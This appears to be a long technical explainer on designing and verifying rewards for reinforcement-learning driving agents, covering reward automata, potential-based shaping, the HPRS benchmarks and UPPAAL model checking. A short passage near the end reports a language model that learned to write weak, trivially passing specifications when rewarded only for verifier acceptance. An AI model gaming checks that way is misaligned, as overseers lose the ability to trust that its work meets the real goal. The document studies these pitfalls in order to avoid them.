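This worked surprisingly well. The formula cannot become true before step 400, so ending the episode removes at most 100 steps with a reward of 2 each, and discounting makes that loss tiny for an agent deciding whether to leave A. The formula also spans the whole episode, although Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short formulas for triggering transitions because their robustness is more informative during a run. The result shows that the extra machine helped, but the reason is less clear.

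A designer could also give a single reward for reaching A, instead of a higher reward at every step afterwards, so that waiting there earns no more than waiting anywhere else.

Gu's automaton creates a similar incentive in S3, where a parked car earns 1 per step. An agent early in training that spends a fraction f of its driving time in S4 and the rest in S1 earns an average of 3 − 4f per step, which is less than 1 if f is above one half. An agent that drives too close to others more than half the time therefore earns more by parking, and may stop driving before it has learned to keep its distance.

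The third task was highway driving, where the car was meant to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane. Three formulas become true after ten steps of, respectively, driving too close to a vehicle in front, driving slowly and driving outside the right lane. The machine attaches a reward or penalty to each event, so it can, for example, give no reward for speed when a collision is near.

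Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained agents with several sets of reward values and tested each agent on 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps. Performance improved with every set. Lowering the reward for staying out of the right lane made agents satisfy the lane formula more often. That formula requires only 15 consecutive steps in the right lane within a period of 100, and the speed formula is equally lenient, so an agent could satisfy both and still drive slowly in the wrong lane most of the time.

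The highway agents therefore still depended on hand-chosen numbers. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues present this as a strength, because an engineer can anticipate the effect of changing the value of a named event. For the most dangerous behaviour, however, they propose adding a shield rather than relying on these numbers. The shield would strictly prohibit a car from accelerating when it is too close to the one in front.

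## Adding step-by-step guidance without changing the optimal policy

Rewards for partial progress help an agent learn, but they can change which behaviour is best, as with the cart that reached region A and stayed there. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a form of guidance that avoids this problem.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher in more promising states. After each step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

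F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that this extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run, discounting them as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so after N steps the total is

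γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, the discount factor is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy. It also lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the best action in each state doesn't change.

Suppose a car is 30 metres from its goal, moves 10 metres per step, and receives a reward of 1 on arrival, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance in tens of metres. Here is a run in which the car waits for one step:

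| Step | What the car does | Potential | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives from 30 m to 20 m | −3 → −2 | 1.2 | 1.200 |
| 2 | Waits at 20 m | −2 → −2 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| 3 | Drives from 20 m to 10 m | −2 → −1 | 1.1 | 0.891 |
| 4 | Reaches the goal | −1 → 0 | 1.0 | 0.729 |

The discounted extra rewards add up to 3, which is −Φ(s₀), with or without the wait (without it, they are 1.2, 0.99 and 0.81). The arrival reward is worth 0.81 without the wait and 0.729 with it, so driving straight to the goal is better by 0.081, the same margin as before shaping.

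The car can't exploit the 0.2 it earns for waiting. If it waits at 20 metres forever, its discounted extra rewards still add up to 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misunderstanding by noting that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and only the discounted total is fixed.

A simpler bonus can change the optimal policy. If the car got a reward of 1 for every 10 metres closer and lost nothing for backing away, driving straight to the goal would return 3.52, while shuttling forever between 30 and 20 metres from the goal would return 5.26.

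### What the theorem requires

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Otherwise the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return and depends on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent gets 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

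The rule applies when an episode ends at a time limit, as well as when it ends in a crash or an arrival. Grześ points out that a state needs zero potential only in episodes that end there, and can keep its usual potential in others.

Because all endings have the same potential, shaping can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one, so the ordinary reward has to. In the example above, a car that crashes 20 metres from the goal goes from a potential of −2 to 0 and gets an extra reward of 2. If the designer adds 4 to every potential except the final zero, the crash gets a shaping reward of −2 instead, but the last step to the goal gets −3.

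Zero final potentials also limit how much an agent can learn from failure. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only reaching the goal is rewarded, these potentials give every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode, so it loses the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

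The potential must also depend only on the state, which for a reward automaton means the product state. This restriction affects comfort because harsh steering is an action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the potential includes the action, shaping lowers the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action. A simpler solution is to store the last few actions in the state.

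Finally, the γ in the shaping formula must equal the discount factor the learning algorithm uses. This is easy to overlook because the two values may be set in different parts of the program.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other extra reward based on transitions preserves the optimal policy in every possible environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves.

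Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the original reward favours bad behaviour. In Gu's automaton, a car at walking pace receives more reward than a faster one. A potential based on distance might help the car find its goal earlier in training, but driving there at walking pace would still be the better policy under that reward.

### Potentials from the automaton's own states

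Choosing a potential by hand takes some knowledge of the task, and a reward machine already contains some of that knowledge. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) extract it automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can pick any transition, and calculate the best possible return from each machine state using value iteration. This method starts every state's value at zero and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing.

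Their example is the errand of bringing coffee to an office, with a reward of 1 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.9. The machine has three states for the errand itself:

- "Delivered" ends the task, so its value is 0.
- "Has coffee" is one transition from the reward, so its value is 1.
- "No coffee" is one transition further away, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

A fourth state, also with a value of 0, ends the task if the agent steps on a decoration. Camacho and colleagues use minus the value as the potential, which gives these rewards:

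| Transition | Ordinary reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picks up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Carries the coffee around | 0 | 0.10 |
| Delivers it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Steps on a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.90 |
| Steps on a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1.00 |

They reverse the sign to encourage the agent to complete the task. As a side effect, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 if it fails immediately. An agent that wanders forever without coffee also collects 0.9 in total, but only 0.59 in the first ten steps, so the agent may be drawn to the decorations early in training. In a driving task, the failure state would be a crash.

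They added the shaping to a form of Q-learning that already updates all machine states from every experience, and tested it in three environments with 30 runs in each. Learning became significantly faster in two grid worlds. In the third, where the agent moves continuously among bouncing balls and learns with a neural network, shaping did not help, which they found counter-intuitive.

One possible reason is that these potentials contain little information. Value iteration counts each machine transition as a single step, even if the coffee is twenty steps away. Until the agent has coffee, it gets 0.09 per step whichever direction it walks. A potential that also measured distance to the next target would give more reward for steps toward it than for steps away.

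This method would not help Gu's automaton. If the reward depends on the state the car enters, the best move from any of the four states is to S1, which gives a reward of 3. With a discount of 0.9, all four states therefore have a value of 30, so the extra reward is the same on every transition. Potentials over machine states help only when the machine records progress through a task.

### Multiplying each goal by the goals above it

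Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) takes its potential from ranked requirements instead of an automaton. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, introduced it in a draft, and the 2025 journal version, *HPRS*, adds benchmarks and a longer proof. The designer writes each requirement with one of four operators:

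| Operator | Satisfied when the condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ensure | holds at every step | Safety |
| achieve | holds at some step | Target |
| conquer | starts to hold at some step and then holds until the end | Target |
| encourage | (always counts as satisfied) | Comfort |

Each task must have exactly one target, which ranks below safety and above comfort. In the main driving task, the safety requirement is that the car never touches a wall, and the target is to complete a full lap. Five comfort requirements, labelled "encourage", cover staying near the centre, driving between 2 and 3.5 metres per second, steering gently and changing the controls smoothly.

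The base reward is 1 for a step into a state that meets the target and 0 for any other step. An episode ends when the car violates a safety requirement, reaches the time limit or meets the target. Early in training, the agent rarely completes a lap, so the potential has to guide its learning.

Each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1. A safety score is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Target and comfort scores fall gradually, from 1 when the condition holds to 0 at the worst possible violation. For example, the comfortable steering limit is 0.1 of the maximum angle. A car steering at 0.46 of the maximum exceeds the limit by 0.36 out of a possible 0.9, so its comfort score is 0.6.

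The potential multiplies every score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements and adds up the results. With S for safety, T for the fraction of the lap completed and C for the sum of the five comfort scores, it is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·C

Suppose the steering score is 0.6, the smoothness score is 0.8 and the other three comfort scores are 1, so C is 4.4:

| Situation | S | T | C | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
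| Safe, halfway round | 1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1 + 0.5 + 2.2 = 3.70 |
| Touching a wall, halfway round | 0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Safe, a tenth of the way round | 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.44 = 1.54 |
| Safe, slightly further than halfway, rougher | 1 | 0.55 | 3.4 | 1 + 0.55 + 1.87 = 3.42 |

Any safe state has a potential of at least 1 and touching a wall gives 0, so safety always comes first. Progress does not always take priority over comfort. The car in the last row is further around the track than the one in the first, but its potential is lower because five comfort scores together can outweigh a little progress. Comfort also counts for more as the lap goes on, though a passenger would see no reason for this.

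### Eight benchmarks and a model car

The journal version tests HPRS on the lap and seven other simulated tasks: following another car, balancing a pole on a cart while passing under an obstacle, landing a spacecraft near an obstacle, walking on two legs over flat and over rough ground, and steering a four-legged and a humanoid robot to a goal. The researchers trained ten agents per task with each reward and tested each agent on 50 episodes.

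They compared HPRS with five other rewards. One is the reward that experts had written for each environment. Two use robustness, either of one formula for the whole task, as in the toaster experiment, or over short windows, as in the method of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh. The last two are weighted sums, with equal weights or with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for safety, target and comfort. These are the percentages of episodes that were safe and reached the target:

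| Task | Expert reward | Whole-task robustness | Windowed robustness | Equal weights | Falling weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 78 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 78 | 87 |
| Lander | 72 | 0 | 49 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Walker, flat | 99 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 43 | 96 |
| Walker, rough | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 85 |
| Driving a lap | 74 | 32 | 0 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Following a car | 97 | 12 | 0 | 73 | 81 | 99 |
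| Four-legged robot | 96 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 7 | 90 |
| Humanoid robot | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

HPRS was the only reward that worked reasonably well everywhere, and its advantage on rough ground was very large. The robustness rewards did badly, probably because one requirement often masks the others. For driving a lap, however, the falling weights did about as well as HPRS, with 96% of episodes safe against 97%. Agents trained with the expert reward completed about as many laps but were safe in only 74% of episodes. When HPRS agents failed, they mostly ran out of time instead of hitting a wall.

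*HPRS* reports results within 5% of the best reward on every task, using a third measure that multiplies success by comfort. In the table above, however, HPRS is 25 points behind the expert reward on the humanoid. The gap is smaller on the third measure because the HPRS humanoids moved more comfortably when they succeeded. The paper ranks reaching the target above comfort, so comfort should not make up for a missed target.

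To follow progress during training, the researchers score whole episodes:

F = (1 if safe) + ½ (1 if the target is met) + ¼ (average share of steps on which the comfort conditions hold)

An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75, a safe one at least 1, and a safe one that meets the target at least 1.5. Fixed weights preserve this order because each class counts once per episode, so comfort adds at most 0.25 regardless of the number of steps. Averaging over many episodes can still reverse the order. A policy that is always safe and comfortable but never meets the target averages 1.25, while one that crashes in every fifth episode and is otherwise perfect averages at least 1.4.

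The researchers also ran the driving policies, at ten decisions per second, on F1TENTH cars, which are a tenth of normal size and have a laser scanner. They varied the simulator's sensor noise and motor response during training so that the policies would tolerate differences in the real car. The lap-driving policy trained on simulated copies of a 21-metre and a 52-metre track, then drove the real 21-metre one. Another policy learned to follow a second car on a 13.5-metre track. Both worked without further training on the real cars. The evidence is pictures and a video, with no count of attempts or collisions, so it shows that the transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

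### Why comfort improved

The journal version also measures what the comfort requirements contribute by training agents without them. These are the average shares of steps on which each comfort condition held in the two driving tasks:

| Condition | With comfort requirements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Lap: near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Lap: above minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Lap: below maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
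| Lap: gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
| Lap: smooth controls | 70% | 32% |
| Following: not too close | 55% | 85% |
| Following: not too far behind | 90% | 61% |
| Following: gentle steering | 23% | 15% |
| Following: smooth controls | 78% | 41% |

Average comfort rose from 40% to 57% in the lap task and from 51% to 62% in the following task, but not every condition improved. The cars stayed above the minimum speed much less often, and the share of steps they spent closer than the comfortable distance to the car in front rose from 15% to 45%.

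These gains are puzzling because the base reward depends only on the target, and comfort appears only in the potential. If shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, comfort requirements cannot make a comfortable policy optimal that wasn't already. *HPRS* presents both the proof and the comfort results but does not discuss how they fit together.

This is partly because the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. The extra reward in HPRS is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), with no discount factor. According to the paper, its proof applies to tasks without discounting, but all eight experiments used a discount of 0.99. The formula also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which the proof requires even without discounting. For example, a car that completes a lap in perfect comfort ends with a potential of 7, while one with a comfort total of 2 ends with 4.

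Adding up the extra rewards over N steps shows what the agent is really maximizing. With a discount factor γ, the total is

−Ψ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²Ψ(s_N₋₁)] + γᴺ⁻¹Ψ(s_N)

The weights on the potentials after s₀ add up to 1, so apart from the constant −Ψ(s₀), the agent receives a weighted average of the potential over the whole drive, comfort included.

The effect is large. If two cars complete a lap at the same steady pace in 200 steps, and one has a comfort total one point higher throughout, that car's return is about 0.43 higher with a discount of 0.99. By comparison, the base reward for completing the lap is worth only 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start. In these experiments, comfort was part of the objective, with a weight that nobody had chosen. It then also matters that the potential does not guarantee the order of progress and comfort, because the agent is no longer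 using the potential only as a guide.

Comfort could also have improved without violating the theorem. Without discounting, every lap within the time limit earns the same base reward, so a rough driver and a smooth one can both be optimal. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can influence which of them the algorithm finds. Training also stopped well short of the optimum in the lap task, where the agents completed only 73% of laps. For Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values, and the behavior of an agent that stops learning early may still reflect those initial values.

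A direct test would repeat the comparison with γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) as the extra reward and a potential of zero at the end of each episode. If the comfort gains disappeared, they would have come from the mismatch. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) includes the discount in a variant that moves safety into separate constraints, but compares it only with the two robustness rewards, not with a version without comfort.

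A designer who wants comfort to count after training has finished should put it in the ordinary reward, as Gu does by lowering the comfort total in S2. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that a direct reward depends on how good the current state is, while a potential-based reward depends on how much the state has improved. A passenger cares about the whole ride, so a car that drives smoothly throughout should receive more reward than one that starts roughly and improves just before it arrives.

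## Checking the reward before training

A designer can use model checking to look for many of the faults described so far before training begins. Model checking searches every state a formal model can reach and tests whether a stated property holds there. Gu uses UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters.

### How UPPAAL searches a model

A UPPAAL model is a network of timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. In Gu's network, one automaton keeps time, two describe how the car's software reads its sensors and picks actions, another describes the car's motion, and others move the obstacles. The reward automaton runs alongside them. Clocks take real values, so even a small network has infinitely many states. UPPAAL groups clock values that it can treat alike into zones, leaving finitely many cases to search.

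The designer writes each property as a query. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, "A" stands for all runs and "E" for at least one, while "[]" stands for every state of a run and "<>" for at least one:

| Query | True if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| A[] p | p holds in every state the model can reach | The car never collides |
| E<> p | the model can reach a state where p holds | The car can get to the goal |
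| E[] p | p holds throughout at least one run | At least one drive has no collision |
| A<> p | every run reaches a state where p holds | The car always arrives in the end |
| p --> q | on every run, q follows whenever p holds | The car always recovers after getting too close |

A single bad state disproves an A[] query. UPPAAL can then produce a counterexample, a run that leads to the bad state, which the designer can replay step by step. The counterexample is often more useful than the verdict because it shows which sequence of events produces the wrong reward.

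### Does each failure lead to the right state?

Three of Gu's queries test whether the reward automaton is in the right state when a condition fails:

- A[] (not safe) implies S4
- A[] (safe and not progressing) implies S3
- A[] (safe, progressing and not comfortable) implies S2

None of these three queries covers a car that is safe, progressing and comfortable. Suppose the designer forgets the transition from S2 back to S1. After one sharp bend, the automaton stays in S2 however smoothly the car drives, and the comfort total keeps falling, but all three queries still hold. The designer can close this gap by adding the query "A[] (safe, progressing and comfortable) implies S1".

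The queries also use the same definitions as the automaton, so they can't reveal a badly written condition. For example, if the comfort condition accepts violent braking, the automaton stays in S1 during an emergency stop, and the S2 query still holds.

Timing can also produce a counterexample when there is no real fault. UPPAAL evaluates a property after every complete transition. If one transition updates the conditions and the next moves the reward automaton, then between the two the car is unsafe while the automaton is still in S1, and the S4 query fails even though no time has passed. Updating both in the same transition avoids this.

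A short program can test the guards alone in every case, because eight combinations of conditions and four starting states give only 32 cases. The model checker UPPAAL is more useful for properties that depend on time or on the running totals.

### Can other rewards make up for danger?

Gu wrote another query to rule out compensation, in which rewards for other goals make up for unsafe behaviour:

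A[] S4 implies w₁ · safety + w₂ · comfort + w₃ · progress ≤ 0

The three quantities could be either the current rates of change or the running totals. Suppose the car drives normally for ten time units and then gets too close to a lorry. With all three weights at 1, the two readings give opposite answers:

| Reading | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Sum | Does the query hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
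| Rates in S4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Totals on entering S4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | No |

The query holds for rates with any positive weights, but a designer could see this from the automaton without a search. No positive weights make it hold for totals, because all three totals are positive when the car enters S4. With equal weights, the car would have to stay in that state for 30 time units before the sum fell to zero.

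The query seems to refer to totals, because in the paper's notation it uses whole-number copies of the variables that store them. Gu reports that his reward queries took less than 20 seconds, but he doesn't say whether the final automaton satisfies this query.

A more useful version would record the sum when the car enters S4 and require that the sum never rise above that value until the car leaves. Gu's automaton satisfies this because the sum falls by 1 per time unit. But this version still allows trades such as the earlier example of squeezing past the parked van.

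To find such trades, the query has to cover whole drives. It describes one drive at a time, so it can't directly compare a risky drive with a safe alternative. But the designer knows that a car waiting safely for an episode of T steps earns a total of T, so the query can require every drive with at least one unsafe step to end with a sum of at most T. Gu's automaton fails this test because the 20-step run in the earlier table has three unsafe steps and a sum of 36.

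A reward of −100 per step in S4 would help only with short drives. The hardest case is a drive with one unsafe step and T − 1 normal ones, which earns 3(T − 1) − 100, and this is more than T whenever T is at least 52. The test also fails when another driver causes the danger, so the designer still has to look at each counterexample.

### Checking the vehicle model first

A query about the reward is of little use if the model of the car is inaccurate or the task is impossible, so Gu recommends several other queries before training.

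One query estimates the probability of a sensor error, which occurs when the software's value for a quantity, such as the distance to the car in front, differs too much from the true value. UPPAAL answers this query by simulating random runs instead of searching every state, and it returns a confidence interval for the probability, as UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* explains. If errors are too likely, the exhaustive queries aren't worth running, because a path that is safe in the software's rounded numbers may not be safe on the road.

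Two exhaustive queries then test whether the task is possible:

- E[] (no collision and not off the road)
- E<> (no collision, not off the road and at the goal)

If either query fails, Gu suggests that, before training, users make decisions more frequent, add actions or extend the time limit. In his test scenario, a left turn at an intersection, the two queries together took less than three seconds.

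Unintended behavior can satisfy either query. A car that stops and stays parked can satisfy the first if nothing hits it. The second tests only the state the car ends up in. A car that hits an obstacle and then drives on to the goal satisfies it if the collision function reports only current collisions and the model lets the car continue after one. The designer can prevent this with a variable that records whether the car has ever collided or left the road.

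Gu deliberately made the sensors worse to see whether simulation would reveal the problem. He ran 100 simulations with each of three settings, with a shield restricting the car's actions:

| Decimal places kept | Time between readings | Did the gap fall below the safe distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | No |

Rounding matters this much because the software calculates each new position from the previous rounded one. Suppose the car is at position 2.0 and moves 0.04 units between readings. If the software rounds to one decimal place, it rounds 2.04 back to 2.0 at every reading. After 100 readings the car is at 6.0, but the software still records it at 2.0.

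Gu chose the third setting for his later experiments. A hundred simulations without a violation are reasonable grounds for choosing a setting, but they are far from proof. If 3% of drives broke the safe distance, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 100 simulations.

He also gives a query for the probability that the gap is *eventually* at least the safe distance. A car that starts far enough away satisfies this immediately, even if it later gets too close. Replacing "eventually" with "always" would test the intended property.

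### A verified reward for a racing car

Before Gu's paper, *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) used UPPAAL to verify a driving reward for a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The car had five goals: stay in the middle of the lane, drive at 100 km/h on straights and slower in bends, avoid damage, avoid getting stuck, and keep away from other cars.

A separate automaton represents each goal, and each of its states has its own reward. For lane position, the states are "centre", "near the edge", "off the road to the left" and "off the road to the right". The program combines the rewards from all the automata into a single number. The researchers verified a model with six automata and 21 states in total.

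Mallozzi and colleagues used small automata to supply values for signals such as speed, lane position and damage, taken at fixed steps from a fixed range. The results therefore don't depend on a model of the car's physics, but they cover only the values tried. If the speed went up in steps of 20 km/h, for example, a mistake that affected only speeds around 91 km/h would go unnoticed.

A programmer could introduce new mistakes when turning a verified design into code, so the software translates the UPPAAL automata into a monitor automatically. It uses LARVA, a tool that generates Java programs for observing other programs as they run. Guards remain guards, clocks become timers, and signals between automata become events in the simulator. During training, the monitor tracks the car and sends the agent its reward. Gu avoids this translation by training the agent in UPPAAL.

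Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with a formula that favours speed along the track and penalises sideways speed and distance from the centre. These are averages over 100 training runs, each of which continued until the car had completed 20 laps:

| Measure | Formula, no opponents | Automata, no opponents | Formula, with opponents | Automata, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
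| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| In the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Without opponents, the automata reduced training time by 38%. With opponents, the reduction was only 8%, and the car got stuck more often, although one of the automata penalises getting stuck. The researchers acknowledge that their reward needs improvement for traffic. They name lane position, speed, angle and damage as signals in the verified model, so UPPAAL may not have checked the rewards for avoiding other cars.

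The automata also reward goals that the formula leaves out, and they set a target speed of 100 km/h instead of the highest possible speed. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from using automata, and it doesn't test whether verification made any difference.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Verification helped Mallozzi and colleagues find mistakes in their rewards, and they print two of the properties they checked. According to the text, the first requires a negative speed reward on a straight road when the car's speed is more than 10 km/h from the target. The formula is narrower:

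A[] (on a straight and target − speed > 10) implies speed reward < 0

The formula constrains the reward only when the car is below the target speed. At 130 km/h, the target minus the speed is −30, so the formula places no requirement on the reward.

The second property is that the combined reward is positive when the car is undamaged, in the centre of a straight road and within 10 km/h of the target speed. But the printed formula has two speed conditions, "speed error < 10" and "target − speed > 10". The paper doesn't define "speed error". If it is the absolute difference from the target, the conditions can never both be true:

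| Speed (km/h) | Speed error < 10 | Target − speed > 10 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | No (20) | Yes (20) | No |
| 95 | Yes (5) | No (5) | No |
| 120 | No (20) | No (−20) | No |

An "implies" formula is true whenever its premise is false, so this property would hold even if the combined reward were always −1,000. If "speed error" instead means speed minus target, both conditions are true at 80 km/h, and the formula requires a positive reward for a car that is 20 km/h too slow. Neither reading matches the description. The mistake may be only in the printed paper, but a "satisfied" result from UPPAAL would not have revealed it.

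A property holds vacuously when part of it has no effect on whether it holds. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never receives a request. They quote IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each of these passes pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite published studies in which people who verify systems did not consider every vacuous pass a problem.

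A simple test for an "implies" property is to replace its conclusion with "false" and check it again. If it still holds, the premise is never true. In UPPAAL, the designer can check this by running E<> on the premise, which should succeed. The second MoVEMo property would fail this test under the absolute-difference reading.

Gu's queries need the same test, especially with a shield. If the shield always keeps the car at a safe distance, the model never enters S4. The S4 query and the compensation query then both hold, even if S4 gives a reward of 1,000 per step. The designer should check the reward automaton without the shield, or use a model in which other vehicles sometimes come too close.

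Language models can also learn to write vacuous specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) describes training a language model to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. When the reward depended on whether the verifier accepted a specification, the model learned to write weak ones that passed trivially. *Re:Form* therefore added a reward based on how specifications compare in logical strength. A designer who lets a language model write a reward automaton's queries should expect the same risk if acceptance is the only test.

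### What a proof leaves out

A proof about the reward doesn't establish that the trained car will drive safely. The property "unsafe implies S4" holds whether the car drives recklessly or carefully. The agent may also fail to find the best policy for a correct reward, so the policy needs its own check.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a vehicle example in which one team trains the agent for an initial 500 episodes with obstacles in random places. A verification team builds a simplified probabilistic model and uses the model checker PRISM to calculate measures such as how often the vehicle is in an unsafe zone.

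A proof does not protect against wrong labels. If a sensor misses a cyclist, the label is "safe" and the automaton stays in S1, but the S4 query still holds because it uses the same label. To expose the error, the designer has to model the true distance separately and write the query in terms of that distance. UPPAAL can represent sensor errors as either random or arbitrary events.

Continuous motion is harder to include. UPPAAL stores the car's true position and speed in "hybrid clocks", variables that change according to differential equations, and leaves them out of the exhaustive search. The search uses whole-number copies, so its results apply to the car's motion as those copies record it. Gu explains that this limit is theoretical, because no algorithm can decide, for every model that mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion, whether the model can reach a given state.

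For particular models, theorem proving can replace the search. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch start with a model of continuous motion that has been proved safe. From this they derive a formula that tests whether an action agrees with the model, and they add a penalty to the reward if it doesn't.

The proof does not determine the size of that penalty. Qian and Mitsch point out that priority between safety and the goal depends entirely on the relative size of the two rewards. One of their remedies is to cube violations, which turns a penalty of 2 into 8 but also reduces 0.5 to 0.125, so an agent has less reason to avoid small violations.

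*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a newer UPPAAL tool for systems with continuous motion. It divides the possible states into cells and uses simulation to approximate the hardest calculations. The tool produces shields but does not check rewards.

### How the cost grows

Small models take little time to check. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) converted ten traffic scenarios into UPPAAL models and searched each for a path that avoids collisions and stays on the road, with every drive limited to ten time units. Nine searches took between 4 and 359 milliseconds. The tenth, with two moving vehicles close to the car, took 3.2 seconds.

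All ten searches found a safe path, and a search can stop as soon as it finds one. To establish that no safe path exists, UPPAAL has to rule out every path, which may take much longer. The timings therefore don't show how quickly a designer could find out that training would be pointless. A[] queries that hold may also take much longer, because proving them requires covering every reachable state.

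Gu and colleagues found that the time needed to search all safe actions exhaustively rises exponentially with the length of the drive. If ten extra time steps made a 30-second search take ten times longer, twenty would make it take 50 minutes, and forty about three and a half days.

Finer rounding also increases the computation needed for the search. If the car can choose any turning speed between −1 and 1, rounding to one decimal place gives it 21 options per decision, and rounding to four gives it 20,001. Two decisions in a row then have 441 or about 400 million combinations, respectively. The designer therefore has to keep positions precise enough to avoid the rounding errors described above, and actions coarse enough to search.

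Gu and colleagues store roads and stationary obstacles as constants, so these don't increase the number of states. Gu's later model also lets the car read its sensors more often than it makes decisions, so it can detect a closing gap without deciding on an action at every reading. For longer drives, Gu and colleagues suggest splitting the route into sections and checking each one separately, but the designer then has to show that every state in which the car can leave one section is a safe starting state for the next.

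## Training with the automaton and what the experiments show

During training, the automaton runs beside the environment, and the agent sees the current state of both.

### Learning on pairs of states

With Q-learning, Toro Icarte and colleagues keep a separate estimate Q(s, u, a) for every environment state s, machine state u and action a. Each training step has five parts:

1. The agent chooses an action a for the current pair (s, u).
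2. The environment moves from s to s′.
3. The labelling function works out which conditions hold.
4. The machine moves from u to u′ and produces the reward r.
5. The program moves Q(s, u, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′).

A neural network can take u as a few extra inputs, one per machine state, with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for the others.

Leaving u out can make the task impossible to learn. In the stop-line machine described earlier, entering the junction earns +1 after a stop and −10 otherwise. An agent that can't see u stores one average for entering. If the car stopped before a fraction p of its entries, that average is

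p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

which is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Q-learning judges a halt by the value of the states that follow it, and to this agent those states look the same whether or not the car halted. When the average is positive, the agent gets it sooner by driving straight through, so it stops less often and the average falls. When the average is negative, the agent does best by never entering the junction. It never learns to stop and then go, however long it trains.

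A designer could easily make this mistake in UPPAAL. Its learning algorithm observes the whole model by default, but the designer can shorten training by listing only some of the variables for it to observe. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the tool then ignores the states of the automata unless the designer lists them too, and learning from a partial view may not converge to an optimal strategy. Gu used such a list but abbreviated it in his paper, so it is unclear whether it included the reward automaton's state. Omitting that state would do little harm in his design if the list covered the measurements behind the three conditions, because those measurements determine the state.

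### One experience, several updates

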